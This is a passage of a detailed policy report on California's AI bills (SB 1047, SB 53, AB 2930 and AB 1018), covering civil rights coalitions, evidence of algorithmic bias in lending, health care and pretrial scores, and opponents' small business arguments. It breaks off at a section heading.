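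Two groups that defend civil liberties online, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, took the position "support if amended" on SB 1047. Oakland Privacy wanted independent review of developers' claims that a model was safe, and a right to sue for people harmed by a safety incident. Individuals have long enforced much of civil rights law through private lawsuits. The June amendments partly met the first request by adding outside audits, but legislators never granted the second. Oakland Privacy supported SB 53 without conditions, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation does not appear in that bill's lists.

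The coalition behind SB 53 had fewer companies than the one behind the earlier bill, but unions and children's groups had joined. Its final list includes SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The organizations that bring discrimination cases stayed out of both coalitions.

### Did any civil rights group oppose SB 1047?

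The record shows no civil rights arguments in the fights over frontier models. The opponents were mostly startups, trade associations and free-market think tanks. The closest to an exception is Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit that, according to the July analysis, promotes "responsible and inclusive AI development". Its position is unclear. In the body of the analysis, committee staff described it as a group that would support the bill if amended, but at the end they listed it under "oppose unless amended". By October the Senate listed it simply as an opponent. Q8 wanted stronger enforcement, including a right for individuals to sue, so its complaints had little in common with those of the startups listed alongside it.

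The Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses also opposed the bill, but it is a business lobby and registered alongside other business lobbies.

Registering a position takes staff time, and civil rights groups with full dockets may skip a bill about models that cost over $100 million to train. Their silence therefore doesn't show indifference or disapproval, but neither side could claim them as allies in the fight over frontier models.

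### Public computing as an equity measure

CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, was the part of both frontier bills closest to an equality measure. Most universities, nonprofits and small firms cannot buy enough computing power to train and study large models, so a public cluster would give them some of the access that large companies already have.

The sponsors presented this as a matter of market power. Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group that co-sponsored both bills, told senators that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favor some customers over others. To address this, SB 1047 originally included a public price list as well as CalCompute. In the sponsors' statements on SB 1047, "discrimination" meant charging one customer more than another.

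The Latino Community Foundation made the most direct racial equality argument for either bill. It warned that without fair access to AI tools, Latino-led nonprofits, small businesses and entrepreneurs "face the threat of being left behind". The foundation said small firms needed SB 1047 because a few corporations already dominated the industry. This countered the opponents' main theme, voiced by Y Combinator, that the bill would crush small firms.

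Its argument relied on weak provisions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the state would hire consultants to plan the cluster, and the plan would include a process for choosing which projects to support. The provisions did not reserve a share for small businesses or for any community. The Department of Technology estimated the cost at about $7.5 million in the first year and $7.4 million a year after that, all for staff, consultants and training. That would have paid for planning and a small team, but not for the machines.

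The August amendments weakened the equity case further. They removed the price rules, which the foundation had given as a reason for its support and Y Combinator had praised in its letter against the bill. They also reduced CalCompute to a consortium that would write a framework, and only if the legislature funded it. SB 53 kept that arrangement. Three of the consortium's 14 seats go to labor organizations and three to stakeholders such as ethicists and consumer advocates, but none is set aside for a civil rights group.

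CalCompute was also the least disputed part of either bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047, praised its inclusion. The main worry came from groups that wanted it to be more public. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that supported SB 1047, warned that donations from regulated companies could lead to regulatory capture. Q8 wanted explicit language to keep the cluster in public hands. SB 53 still allows the University of California to accept private donations for it.

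The sponsors of SB 53 put CalCompute first when they described the bill. In a coalition letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, put it ahead of the safety disclosures that took up most of the bill's text. The Economic Security Project (2025), the parent organization of the California group, also put it first in its press release on the day of the signing. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that the cluster was meant "to counter the imbalance in access to AI infrastructure". But equal access to computing is different from fair treatment by software. CalCompute might help a researcher at a state university audit a tenant-screening program, but it doesn't protect the tenant whom the program turns down.

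### The employees' warning

The other link to inequality came from an open letter that current and former employees of frontier AI companies published in June 2024, asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Assembly staff quoted one sentence of it in their August analyses of SB 1047. In that sentence, the employees wrote that the risks "range from the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

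The sentence places inequality and catastrophe on one scale, as harms that could come from the same companies, but doesn't present inequality as a cause of catastrophe. Outsiders can't easily inspect these companies, and the employees' case for whistleblower protection rested on that secrecy. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

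In July the Assembly Judiciary Committee accepted this reasoning and broadened the bill to let employees report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if their employer had broken no law. But the definition of critical harm still covered only catastrophes. It left out the entrenchment of inequality, which the employees had named first in the sentence that helped to justify the change.

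If an engineer at an AI company had reported that a model scored Black loan applicants lower than white applicants with the same finances, SB 1047's new whistleblower protection would not have covered the report. Existing law might have, because California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and racial discrimination in lending is illegal. This is a fair defense of the narrow clause, since a colleague worried about bioweapons had no such law to rely on. The defense is weaker if only the lender broke the law and the developer supplied the model, a gap that the bills on automated decisions tried to close.

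Supporters of SB 53 argued for whistleblower protections in broader terms. Senate staff wrote that AI models increasingly power health care, finance, employment and education, and that dangerous systems may go into use when employees can't safely speak up. The bills on automated decisions cover the same fields. But SB 53 protects only reports of catastrophic risk or of breaches of its disclosure rules. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Software that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants one at a time would not meet that definition.

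Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, made a different argument about power. She said that the people setting AI safety standards were so few that they could "fit in a minivan" (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Her argument is about democracy, and it would apply just as well to a company that sells résumé-ranking software.

### Present harms against catastrophic ones

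Critics of SB 1047 said it aimed at the wrong harms. According to the committee's summary, Q8 objected to a focus on "long-term catastrophic outcomes rather than immediate AI-enabled harms". Lofgren wrote that the bill "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". The Chamber of Progress called the bill's premise "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". CalChamber, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications".

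These critics wanted different things. Q8 cared about present harms, but it proposed cutting the bill down to CalCompute alone, which would have protected nobody from a biased program. CalChamber's principle would seem to favor laws on hiring, firing and lending software, since those are high-risk applications by most definitions. Yet CalChamber later led the opposition to SB 947, the bill on firing by software. It could answer that it objected to the bill's drafting, not its subject, but its complaint about SB 1047 is still weak evidence that it wanted laws on high-risk applications.

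Newsom drew on a similar argument in his veto message. He faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data", which is close to what the automated decision bills regulate. He also listed current risks that other bills had addressed that year, including deepfakes, threats to online privacy and disruptions in the workforce, but not discrimination. AB 2930, which would have addressed it, had died on the Senate floor a month earlier.

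Supporters mainly answered the charge that the risks were hypothetical. Wiener, Olle and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, told Lovely they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. Three leading AI researchers and a prominent scholar of internet law wrote that such risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff cited past examples, including the 2010 stock market "flash crash", the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline. These showed that cyberattacks and automated trading can do great damage, but none involved a frontier model.

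### Did the two kinds of bill compete?

None of those answers addresses the worry that a frontier bill takes attention away from discrimination bills that need it. Legislators have limited time, and a governor who signs one AI bill may feel less pressure to sign another. The best reply to this worry is what the groups and legislators did.

The two sponsors of AB 1018, SEIU California and TechEquity, supported SB 1047 in July 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, also supported SB 53. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote all three of the bills on discriminatory software, voted for SB 1047 in two committees and on the Assembly floor. These supporters had as much reason as anyone to see the frontier bills as rivals to their own.

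The two campaigns overlapped only partly, and their bills had no sponsor in common. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) published a coalition letter supporting AB 1018 in April 2025, and EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) put the coalition at 48 organizations. EPIC is on neither frontier list. The coalition wrote that automated decision systems "have long existed in our communities", while Assembly staff described SB 1047's models as "not yet known to exist". A privacy or tenants' group could reasonably put its effort into the systems its members already faced.

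The outcomes don't clearly show whether legislators traded one kind of bill for the other. In 2024 the bills on frontier models and on decision software both failed, so neither kind succeeded at the other's expense. On September 12, 2025, the Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, and the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan announced a pause of AB 1018 that it called "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians". A trade could explain the different results, but so could the bills' reach. SB 53 put its main duties on a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while AB 1018 applied to thousands of firms that make or use decision software. The difference in reach fits the opposition better, since eight groups appear on the Senate's final list of SB 53's opponents and more than 70 opposed AB 1018.

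## What was the civil rights case for regulating automated decisions?

Several civil rights groups were listed as supporters of AB 1018, though none were listed for the frontier bills. Supporters of AB 1018 and its two predecessors argued that software was already making biased decisions about loans, jobs, homes and medical care. They said the people affected seldom knew this, and so couldn't use California's existing anti-discrimination laws. Opponents agreed that those laws covered software, but doubted that the software was worse than the people it replaced or that anyone needed new rights to challenge it.

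### Three versions of one bill

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan took her model from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document the White House published in October 2022. Its principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should respect privacy, and that people should get notice and be able to reach a human.

AB 331, introduced in 2023, would have required developers and deployers to assess their tools for discrimination and send each assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days. It would also have let individual Californians sue a deployer that broke the rules. AB 2930 dropped that right in 2024 and would have given the department assessments only on request, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). The table compares the second and third bills as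 they stood at their first hearings.

| Duty | AB 2930, April 2024 | AB 1018, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers and deployers assess each tool every year for harm to protected groups | Developers evaluate each system every year for accuracy and for unequal effects on protected groups |
| Notice | At or before the decision | Before the decision, and again within five days after it |
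| Correction | None | 30 days to correct personal information |
| Human alternative or appeal | Another process on request, if the tool alone decides and an alternative is technically feasible | A right to opt out beforehand, and 30 days to appeal afterward |
| Outside audit | None | For all developers, and for deployers whose system affects 6,000 or more people in three years |
| Ban on discriminatory tools | Yes | No new ban; existing law applies |
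| Largest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation, only where discrimination is involved | $25,000 per violation of any kind |

AB 2930 would have banned "algorithmic discrimination", which its final version defined as unlawful discrimination. A company testing its own product would have had to decide whether the product broke the law and record its conclusion. AB 1018 instead required facts. Developers had to record whether they meant the system to treat protected groups differently (disparate treatment), whether it was likely to affect them differently (disparate impact), whether any difference was necessary, and what alternatives they had considered. The committee's staff wrote in April 2025 that the aim was to create a record that people could use under existing law.

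The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed AB 2930 to employment, and Bauer-Kahan then shelved it. She told CalMatters that California had strong anti-discrimination protections "but under these systems we need more information." AB 1018 restored the other areas, including housing, credit, health care, pretrial release and sentencing, though she later gave up the opt-out and the deployers' audits in negotiations.

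### How a biased score escapes the law

Suppose a landlord in Fresno buys a program that scores rental applicants, and the vendor trained it on past eviction filings. If landlords used to file against Black tenants more readily than against white tenants with the same payment history, the program will learn to give lower scores to applicants with traits those Black tenants had in common, such as a previous address or a type of debt. This can happen even if the program's data doesn't include race.

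A Black applicant who has never missed a rent payment gets a score of 41, and the landlord rents to someone else. The landlord doesn't know why the score was low. The applicant gets a form email and doesn't know she was scored.

A Black renter whose application was scored by software and rejected by a landlord may well have a legal claim. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers jobs and housing, and it allows disparate impact claims, which don't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. But she would need to know that software had scored her, and then to show that it scored Black applicants lower as a group, when all she has is her own rejection. Under AB 1018, the notice would have told her about the score, and the developer's evaluation would have recorded the pattern. The evaluation would have gone to the landlord and, on request, to the Attorney General, so she would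 have had to get it through a lawsuit or hope that the state sued.

A person would have a harder time challenging an automated decision outside jobs and housing. The Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses of every kind but bars only intentional discrimination. The committee's staff pointed out that a court may treat disparate impact as evidence of intent, but a vendor that removed race from its data could cite that as evidence against intent.

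The claim that people never learn about the score is overstated for lending. Federal law already requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were denied credit and how to dispute the information, as a coalition of financial trade groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee. The claim is much more convincing for hiring, where rejected applicants commonly get no reason, and for health care, where a score may rule a patient out of a program she never learns existed.

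### The lending study

In its April 2025 letter, which EPIC published, the coalition relied on two examples. One was that banks had used lending models "twice as likely to deny Black applicants" as white applicants with the same financial profile. The letter cites *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), an investigation by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner for The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom.

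Martinez and Kirchner analyzed more than two million conventional home purchase loan applications from 2019, using data that lenders must report to the federal government. Holding 17 factors constant, including income and debt, they found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70 percent for Native American applicants, 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 40 percent for Latino applicants.

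In its letter, the coalition rounded 80 percent more likely up to "twice as likely." If lenders reject 5 in every 100 white applicants with a given profile, 80 percent more means they reject 9 in every 100 Black applicants, and twice as likely means they reject 10. The exaggeration is small, but the letter was evidence for a bill about accuracy, and the Senate's analyses repeat the same sentence.

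A bigger problem with using the study this way is that it measured lenders' decisions, which depend on software, loan officers and the lenders' own policies. Martinez and Kirchner argued that the approval software used across the mortgage industry, and an old credit scoring formula built into it, drove much of the gap, but the public data can't separate the software's effect from the rest. The data also leave out applicants' credit scores. Lenders' trade groups objected that these could explain some of the gap, and they probably do. But credit scores also reflect past discrimination, so a smaller gap after adjusting for them isn't necessarily fair.

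From the start, AB 1018 exempted the use of a consumer credit score, the part of the system that the investigation blamed most directly.

### The health care study

The other example is better supported. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help, such as more nursing time and easier access to appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 percent were automatically enrolled for the extra help, and doctors considered enrolling those above a lower cutoff.

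The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, which meant the score did not work equally well for both groups. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

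The program did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white one, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than white patients who were just as sick. When the researchers retrained it on a mix of health and cost measures, the bias fell by 84 percent.

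This example strongly supports a bill that requires testing. The bias was large and unintended, the hospitals using the program had apparently missed it, and a comparison across patients exposed it and pointed to a fix. The example gives much less support to the bill's rights to notice and correction. A notice that software had scored her would have told a Black patient nothing about the bias, because only a comparison across a whole group can find a bias like this one. She would also have found no mistake to correct, because the program had her costs right. Those rights help a person whose file contains an error, such as somebody else's eviction.

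Later amendments narrowed the bill's coverage of both examples. In July 2025 they exempted financial firms from the developer's duties for their own lending systems, and in August 2026 they added an exemption tied to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

### Other evidence before the legislature

Committee staff added cases from hiring, childbirth, child welfare and criminal courts. In 2014 Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 its engineers had found that the software marked women down for technical jobs, and the company abandoned it. The Senate Judiciary Committee called this a case of "deployment", although the tool was experimental. Because Amazon found the problem itself, the case supports both the bill's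 premise that testing works and the industry's reply that careful companies already test.

A 2007 calculator estimated whether a woman could safely attempt a vaginal birth after a cesarean section. It gave Black and Latina women worse odds than non-Hispanic white women, and staff wrote that doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result. The bias came from the calculator's design rather than from old data, because it asked for the patient's race and ethnicity and subtracted points. AB 1018's duty to document intended disparate treatment seems well suited to such a tool.

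The child welfare case is a poor match for AB 1018. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted a program in 2016 to predict which families social workers should investigate. The county's data came only from families who used public services such as Medicaid, so the program singled out poorer families. AB 1018 adopted the Unruh Act's list of protected characteristics, which does not include poverty. A developer would have had to report the skew only if it also affected a listed group unequally, such as one defined by race or disability.

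Staff also argued that many of these tools don't work, regardless of whom they assess. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high marks from a video interview program while reading a Wikipedia entry aloud in German. A sepsis prediction tool used at hundreds of hospitals missed two thirds of cases. The bill's requirement to measure accuracy addressed this problem and would protect white and Black applicants equally. That gave the bill a consumer protection argument as well as a civil rights one, but the coalition's letter put discrimination first.

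### Who signed up

On September 8, 2025 the Office of Senate Floor Analyses counted 57 supporters of AB 1018, including its two sponsors, SEIU California and TechEquity Action. Among them were:

- **Civil rights and racial justice groups:** the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California, the Greenlining Institute and Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California
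- **Women's legal groups:** Equal Rights Advocates and the California Women's Law Center
- **Unions:** nine unions and federations, whose members include firefighters, teachers, dockworkers and musicians
- **Consumer and privacy groups:** Consumer Reports, EPIC, Oakland Privacy and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse
- **Tenant and criminal justice groups:** ACCE Action, Housing Now!, Smart Justice California and La Defensa

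The Greenlining Institute's *Comment Letter* made the racial justice argument most plainly. It said the stakes were "especially high" for communities of color and used the same mortgage and health care examples.

The American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund were also not on this list, so regional organizations and legal aid groups made up the civil rights side of the campaign. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity had helped organize an AI working group of privacy, labor and human rights groups, according to KQED.

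Not everyone who worried about biased software wanted these bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 2930 because it set one standard for private firms and government agencies in very different fields. The group agreed that some general principles might exist but thought applying them depended too much on context. The September 2025 list of supporters and opponents of AB 1018 does not include the foundation.

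### Why Microsoft and Workday backed AB 2930

In April 2024 the positions had been almost the reverse. Only Microsoft, Workday (which sells software for hiring and managing staff) and Secure Justice, a small nonprofit, supported AB 2930 unconditionally. TechEquity, SEIU California and the Greenlining Institute would support the bill only if Bauer-Kahan amended it.

Microsoft told the committee that AB 2930 matched its own framework for responsible AI, which also relies on impact assessments. It said that "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily" and that rules in different places should work together. Workday wrote that waiting to see what happened was "unworkable" and that rules were needed to close a gap in public trust. It also liked the bill's limited scope, because it thought bills that try to settle every question about AI at once tend to fail.

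Both companies also had commercial reasons, though they described them in terms of trust. A firm that already writes impact assessments would spend little to comply with a law that makes its competitors write them too. Workday's customers are employers, who would be liable for a discriminatory hiring tool, and a standard assessment would help reassure them. Workday was also facing a lawsuit filed in 2023 by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who said its screening software had helped reject him from more than 100 jobs.

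AB 2930's terms were also mild. Companies would assess their own tools, without outside auditors, and would have 45 days to fix a violation before they could be sued. Individuals couldn't sue under the bill. The labor and civil rights groups wanted independent auditors and a wider definition of the tools covered. The bill applied only to tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, so an employer could avoid it by having a manager approve the software's recommendation without review. The committee changed "controlling" to "substantial" that month. A year later, AB 1018 covered any system that made or "facilitated" a decision, and added independent auditors.

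Labor and civil rights groups then became the bill's core supporters, and the companies dropped out. Neither Microsoft nor Workday is among AB 1018's registered supporters or opponents in September 2025. BSA, a software trade group that includes both companies, went from "support if amended" on AB 2930 to opposing AB 1018. KQED names Microsoft among the technology companies that lobbied against AB 2930 in 2024. Microsoft may have changed its position as the bill changed, or KQED may have grouped it with the other companies by mistake. The committee's records don't show which.

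### Opponents' civil rights arguments

CalChamber's coalition answered with a civil rights argument as well as one about cost. It wrote that discrimination by software "is already prohibited under our anti-discrimination laws" because those laws protect rights regardless of the technology used. This is correct, as two cases show. The federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over software that targeted housing ads partly by users' race, national origin and sex, and settled in 2022. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman sue under the Unruh Act over advertising tools that she said had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex.

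Bauer-Kahan's side didn't dispute this, but argued that people can't enforce a law against something they can't see. The Meta case needed a federal investigation, and Mobley could name Workday because the employers' application pages ran on its platform. Most people turned down by software have no federal investigation to rely on and no similar way to identify the vendor.

The coalition would accept a bill that required companies to assess their systems, but it wanted the notices, the opt-out and the appeal "deleted in full", as "wholly unrelated to and unnecessary for" a bill about assessments. That position is sensible if the problem is a faulty product, since the assessment finds the fault, but if people can't use the rights they have, it removes the part of the bill that matters most to them. Some of the coalition's practical objections were fair. For example, the committee's staff admitted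 that an employer who has filled a job can't easily give it to the person who wins an appeal.

CalChamber also said that the bill changed the meaning of discrimination. Staff called the relevant clause an "evidentiary truism" because it stated only that compliance with AB 1018 was relevant to a discrimination claim, not decisive. But the bill required companies to record disparate impacts that the Unruh Act does not forbid, and a plaintiff could have used those records as evidence of intent. Supporters considered this the purpose of the records, but a company's lawyer would see it as a reason not to use the software.

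The coalition argued that software can be fairer than people. It said auditors can check the record of a program's decisions, while a manager's prejudice is "more subtle and harder to detect". It also argued that rules that discourage companies from using software would push decisions back to people, who have a long record of discriminating. TechNet (2025) likewise urged legislators in August 2025 to recognize that the technology could reduce bias.

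In the health care study, researchers found the bias, measured it and removed most of it, which would be very hard to do with thousands of doctors' private judgments. But they could do this only because a hospital gave them the scores and records. Such records don't help anyone if the company that holds them never checks them, and AB 1018 would have required companies to do so.

### Risk scores in the courts

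The Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, opposed AB 1018 unless legislators exempted the courts. Many counties use pretrial risk assessment tools, which score how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges consider the score when deciding whether to release the person before trial.

The Senate's summary of the council's position says these tools "minimize bias in pretrial detention situations", but the council's own letter, the Judicial Council of California's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), says only that the law already requires checks for bias. The council also argued that the universities, nonprofits and state governments that built the tools could not afford to comply, so courts would lose the tools and defendants would wait longer in jail for a hearing. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025),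 the council added that its reports showed the tools to be "generally accurate" in predicting new offenses and court appearances.

California already required much of the testing for pretrial tools that AB 1018 would have required elsewhere. SB 36, from 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate each tool at least every three years, and defines validation to include measuring "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity (California Legislature, 2019). A defendant can also contest detention before a judge, an option a rejected job applicant doesn't have.

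Accuracy doesn't settle whether a score is fair, though. The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that ProPublica studied in Broward County, Florida, in 2016. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of the Black defendants as higher risk and 23.5 percent of the white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example shows:

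| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 45 | 15 |
| Rated high risk and not arrested again | 30 | 10 |

The tool's ratings are equally accurate for both groups. In each group, 60 percent of people rated high risk are arrested again (45 of 75 in Group A and 15 of 25 in Group B), as are 20 percent of people rated low risk (5 of 25 and 15 of 75). But among people who are not arrested again, the tool rated 60 percent of Group A as high risk (30 of 50), compared with 14 percent of Group B (10 of 70). When the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can make both comparisons equal. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and a reader can't tell which one the courts chose from a report that the tool is "generally accurate."

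Rearrest is also a doubtful measure of crime because it depends on where the police go. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch told Courthouse News that the people police stop and search most will "have worse risk scores". He also objected that a score seems authoritative, which makes it harder to challenge than a judge. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2018), a national coalition, had warned that the Judicial Council's proposed rules for these tools could worsen racial disparities. SB 36 was the legislature's compromise with such critics.

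The council needed to show that judges with a score detain fewer people unfairly than judges without one, but neither its letter nor its floor alert makes that comparison. Its practical warning that defendants would stay in jail longer without the tools is more persuasive. The exemption it asked for was narrow enough to grant without changing the rest of the bill.

### Rules from two agencies

While AB 1018 was pending, two state agencies wrote their own rules. The Civil Rights Council, which makes rules for the Civil Rights Department, spelled out how the Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to software used in employment. Its rules took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that an employer can break the law by using an ADS that discriminates. They also cover software that only assists a human decision, so a manager's approval doesn't exempt the employer. Employers must keep the data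 from these systems for four years. The rules don't require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did and how well. Employers also don't have to tell applicants about the software.

The California Privacy Protection Agency addressed automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law. Its March 2024 draft overlapped with AB 2930 on notice, opt-outs and risk assessments, and staff advised Bauer-Kahan to align the two. Starting January 1, 2027, the final rules require a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care, to tell people beforehand. The business must also explain on request how the technology reached the result, and let people opt out unless an exception applies. One exception lets the business offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

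These rules require much of the notice that AB 1018's supporters wanted, but in fewer cases. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, which raises the rubber stamp problem again. They also cover only businesses subject to the privacy law, mostly those that have more than about $26 million in yearly revenue or trade in the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians. The landlord in Fresno with one small building would probably be exempt. So would a county that uses software to decide who gets public benefits, because the privacy law doesn't apply to government. Neither agency requires developers to test their software for racial disparities before selling it.

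## How did opponents turn the automated decision bills into a small business issue?

Opponents of AB 1018 focused on the firms that buy scoring software, many of which are small, while supporters focused on the people it scores. The opponents had a stronger small business argument than those who fought SB 1047, because AB 1018 put duties on anyone who used a scoring program to decide about a tenant, a worker or a patient.

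Opponents argued, often in the same paragraph, that the bill would regulate small firms directly as deployers, that software vendors would pass their compliance costs on to small customers, and that small firms unsure what the law covered would avoid AI altogether. These claims need to be tested separately because a bill can exempt every small deployer and still raise software prices, and a vague bill can deter firms it doesn't cover.

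### The letters and the ads

CalChamber labeled AB 1018 a Cost Driver, its term for bills that it says raise the cost of living or doing business. CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a June 24 coalition letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that smaller businesses faced "significant – if not devastating – liability" for errors that harmed nobody. The coalition asked legislators to exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees, and called this a place "to start".

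A day earlier, 12 business owners had sent the same committee a one-page letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (Wall, Elkins and colleagues, 2025). They included the owners of a bicycle shop in Salinas, a scuba business in Granite Bay and an insurance agency in Rocklin. They wrote that the bill would force the makers of AI tools to raise prices, which would push small businesses "even further behind". On August 25, Wall and colleagues sent the same text to the Senate Appropriations Committee with 21 signers. The Connected Commerce Council, a small business group that Google and Amazon have funded, published both letters.

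The technology industry's own ads were less specific. CalMatters reported in September 2025 that TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, ran video ads saying AB 1018 would stifle job growth, raise costs and punish the state's fastest-growing industries. CalMatters also listed Kaiser Permanente, Andreessen Horowitz and the health software company Epic Systems among the opponents. None of these three is a small business. Andreessen Horowitz objected partly because the bill would regulate AI beyond California.

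Two other groups spoke for employers. SHRM (2025), the professional society for human resources staff, with nearly 30,000 members in California, wrote to Bauer-Kahan on March 31. The Orange County Business Council published its objections in August 2026, after the bill had become much narrower.

### Small firms as deployers

AB 1018 did regulate small firms directly in 2025. Its July 17 text, in CalMatters' database, defined a deployer as any person, partnership, public agency or corporation that used a covered system to make or facilitate a consequential decision, with no minimum size. CalChamber was right that the bill reached businesses with one employee, and it also reached businesses with none.

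Earlier versions of the legislation were easier on small firms. AB 331 exempted deployers with fewer than 25 employees from its impact assessments unless their tool affected more than 999 people a year, and AB 2930 had a similar exemption. According to SHRM, AB 1018 originally exempted deployers that had fewer than 55 employees and affected fewer than 6,000 people in three years.

SHRM called this exemption "insufficient and ineffective" because a single job posting can attract thousands of applications, making it "nearly impossible" for small firms to qualify. That is true of some employers but not of many others. A 40-person software company that advertises remote jobs nationally might pass 6,000 applicants in a few months, while a bakery that hires four people a year from 100 applicants each would affect 1,200 people in three years.

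Bauer-Kahan did not widen the exemption. By June CalChamber was describing the bill as covering firms of every size, and the July texts contain no employee threshold. The bill still used the 6,000 figure for other purposes. Until July 17 it determined which deployers needed an outside audit. It also determined when deployers took on a developer's duties if they had received no documentation from their vendor or had used a tool in a way the vendor hadn't approved.

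CalChamber's proposed limit of 100 employees would have exempted most employers in the state, including many whose decisions affect a lot of people. A property company with 30 employees, for example, can screen thousands of applicants a year. The number of people affected is a better measure of possible harm than the number of employees, although it is harder for a small firm to track.

A firm also had no duties unless it used a covered tool in a decision about work, housing or another listed subject. AB 1018 would have applied to the bicycle shop in Salinas if it used software to rank job applicants or recommend who worked which shifts, but not if it used AI only to write advertisements or keep its books. The 2025 text also listed places of public accommodation, a legal term that includes shops, so the bill might have covered software that offered customers different prices.

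Some of the signers, including the insurance agency, an optometry practice and a counseling practice, worked in listed fields. But the letter mentions only "several AI tools" and doesn't name a tool or a decision, so it doesn't show how many of the 21 would have had any duties.

### Higher software prices

In their letter, the owners made the simplest version of the vendor argument, that a developer would have tried to pass the cost of the yearly evaluations and outside audits on to its customers, including small ones.

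How much prices would have risen depends largely on how many customers share the cost, and neither the owners nor CalChamber gave a figure. If the evaluation and audit cost a vendor $200,000 a year, a vendor with 2,000 customers would need another $100 a year from each, while one with 50 customers would need $4,000, enough for a small landlord to notice. The fixed cost argument from the SB 1047 fight therefore applies better here, but mainly to small vendors and the customers of specialized products.

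CalChamber also argued that there were too few auditors and that a surge in demand from a legal mandate would let them charge "inflated fees". This was a reasonable worry about a mandate that started at once, but it was weaker after July 17, when the amendments delayed audits until 2030 and gave new auditors more than four years to enter the market. CalChamber answered in its August 13 letter that a delay "kicks" the problems with audits "down the road". It added that the most likely auditors were developers' own competitors, who would see confidential information.

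The owners' claim that higher prices would put them further behind large companies is harder to support, because large companies buy from the same vendors and would pay more too. A large company that builds its own hiring software would be a developer under the bill and would have to pay for the whole evaluation itself.

The argument that small businesses would fall behind is stronger when applied to the deployers' own duties. CalChamber and SHRM pointed to the right to opt out, which would have forced a firm to run one process with the software and another without it. A large employer could assign staff to the second process, but a firm with one office manager might give up the software. CalChamber wrote that this would widen "the very gap that AI has helped smaller businesses bridge." The July 17 amendments removed the opt-out.

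### Uncertainty

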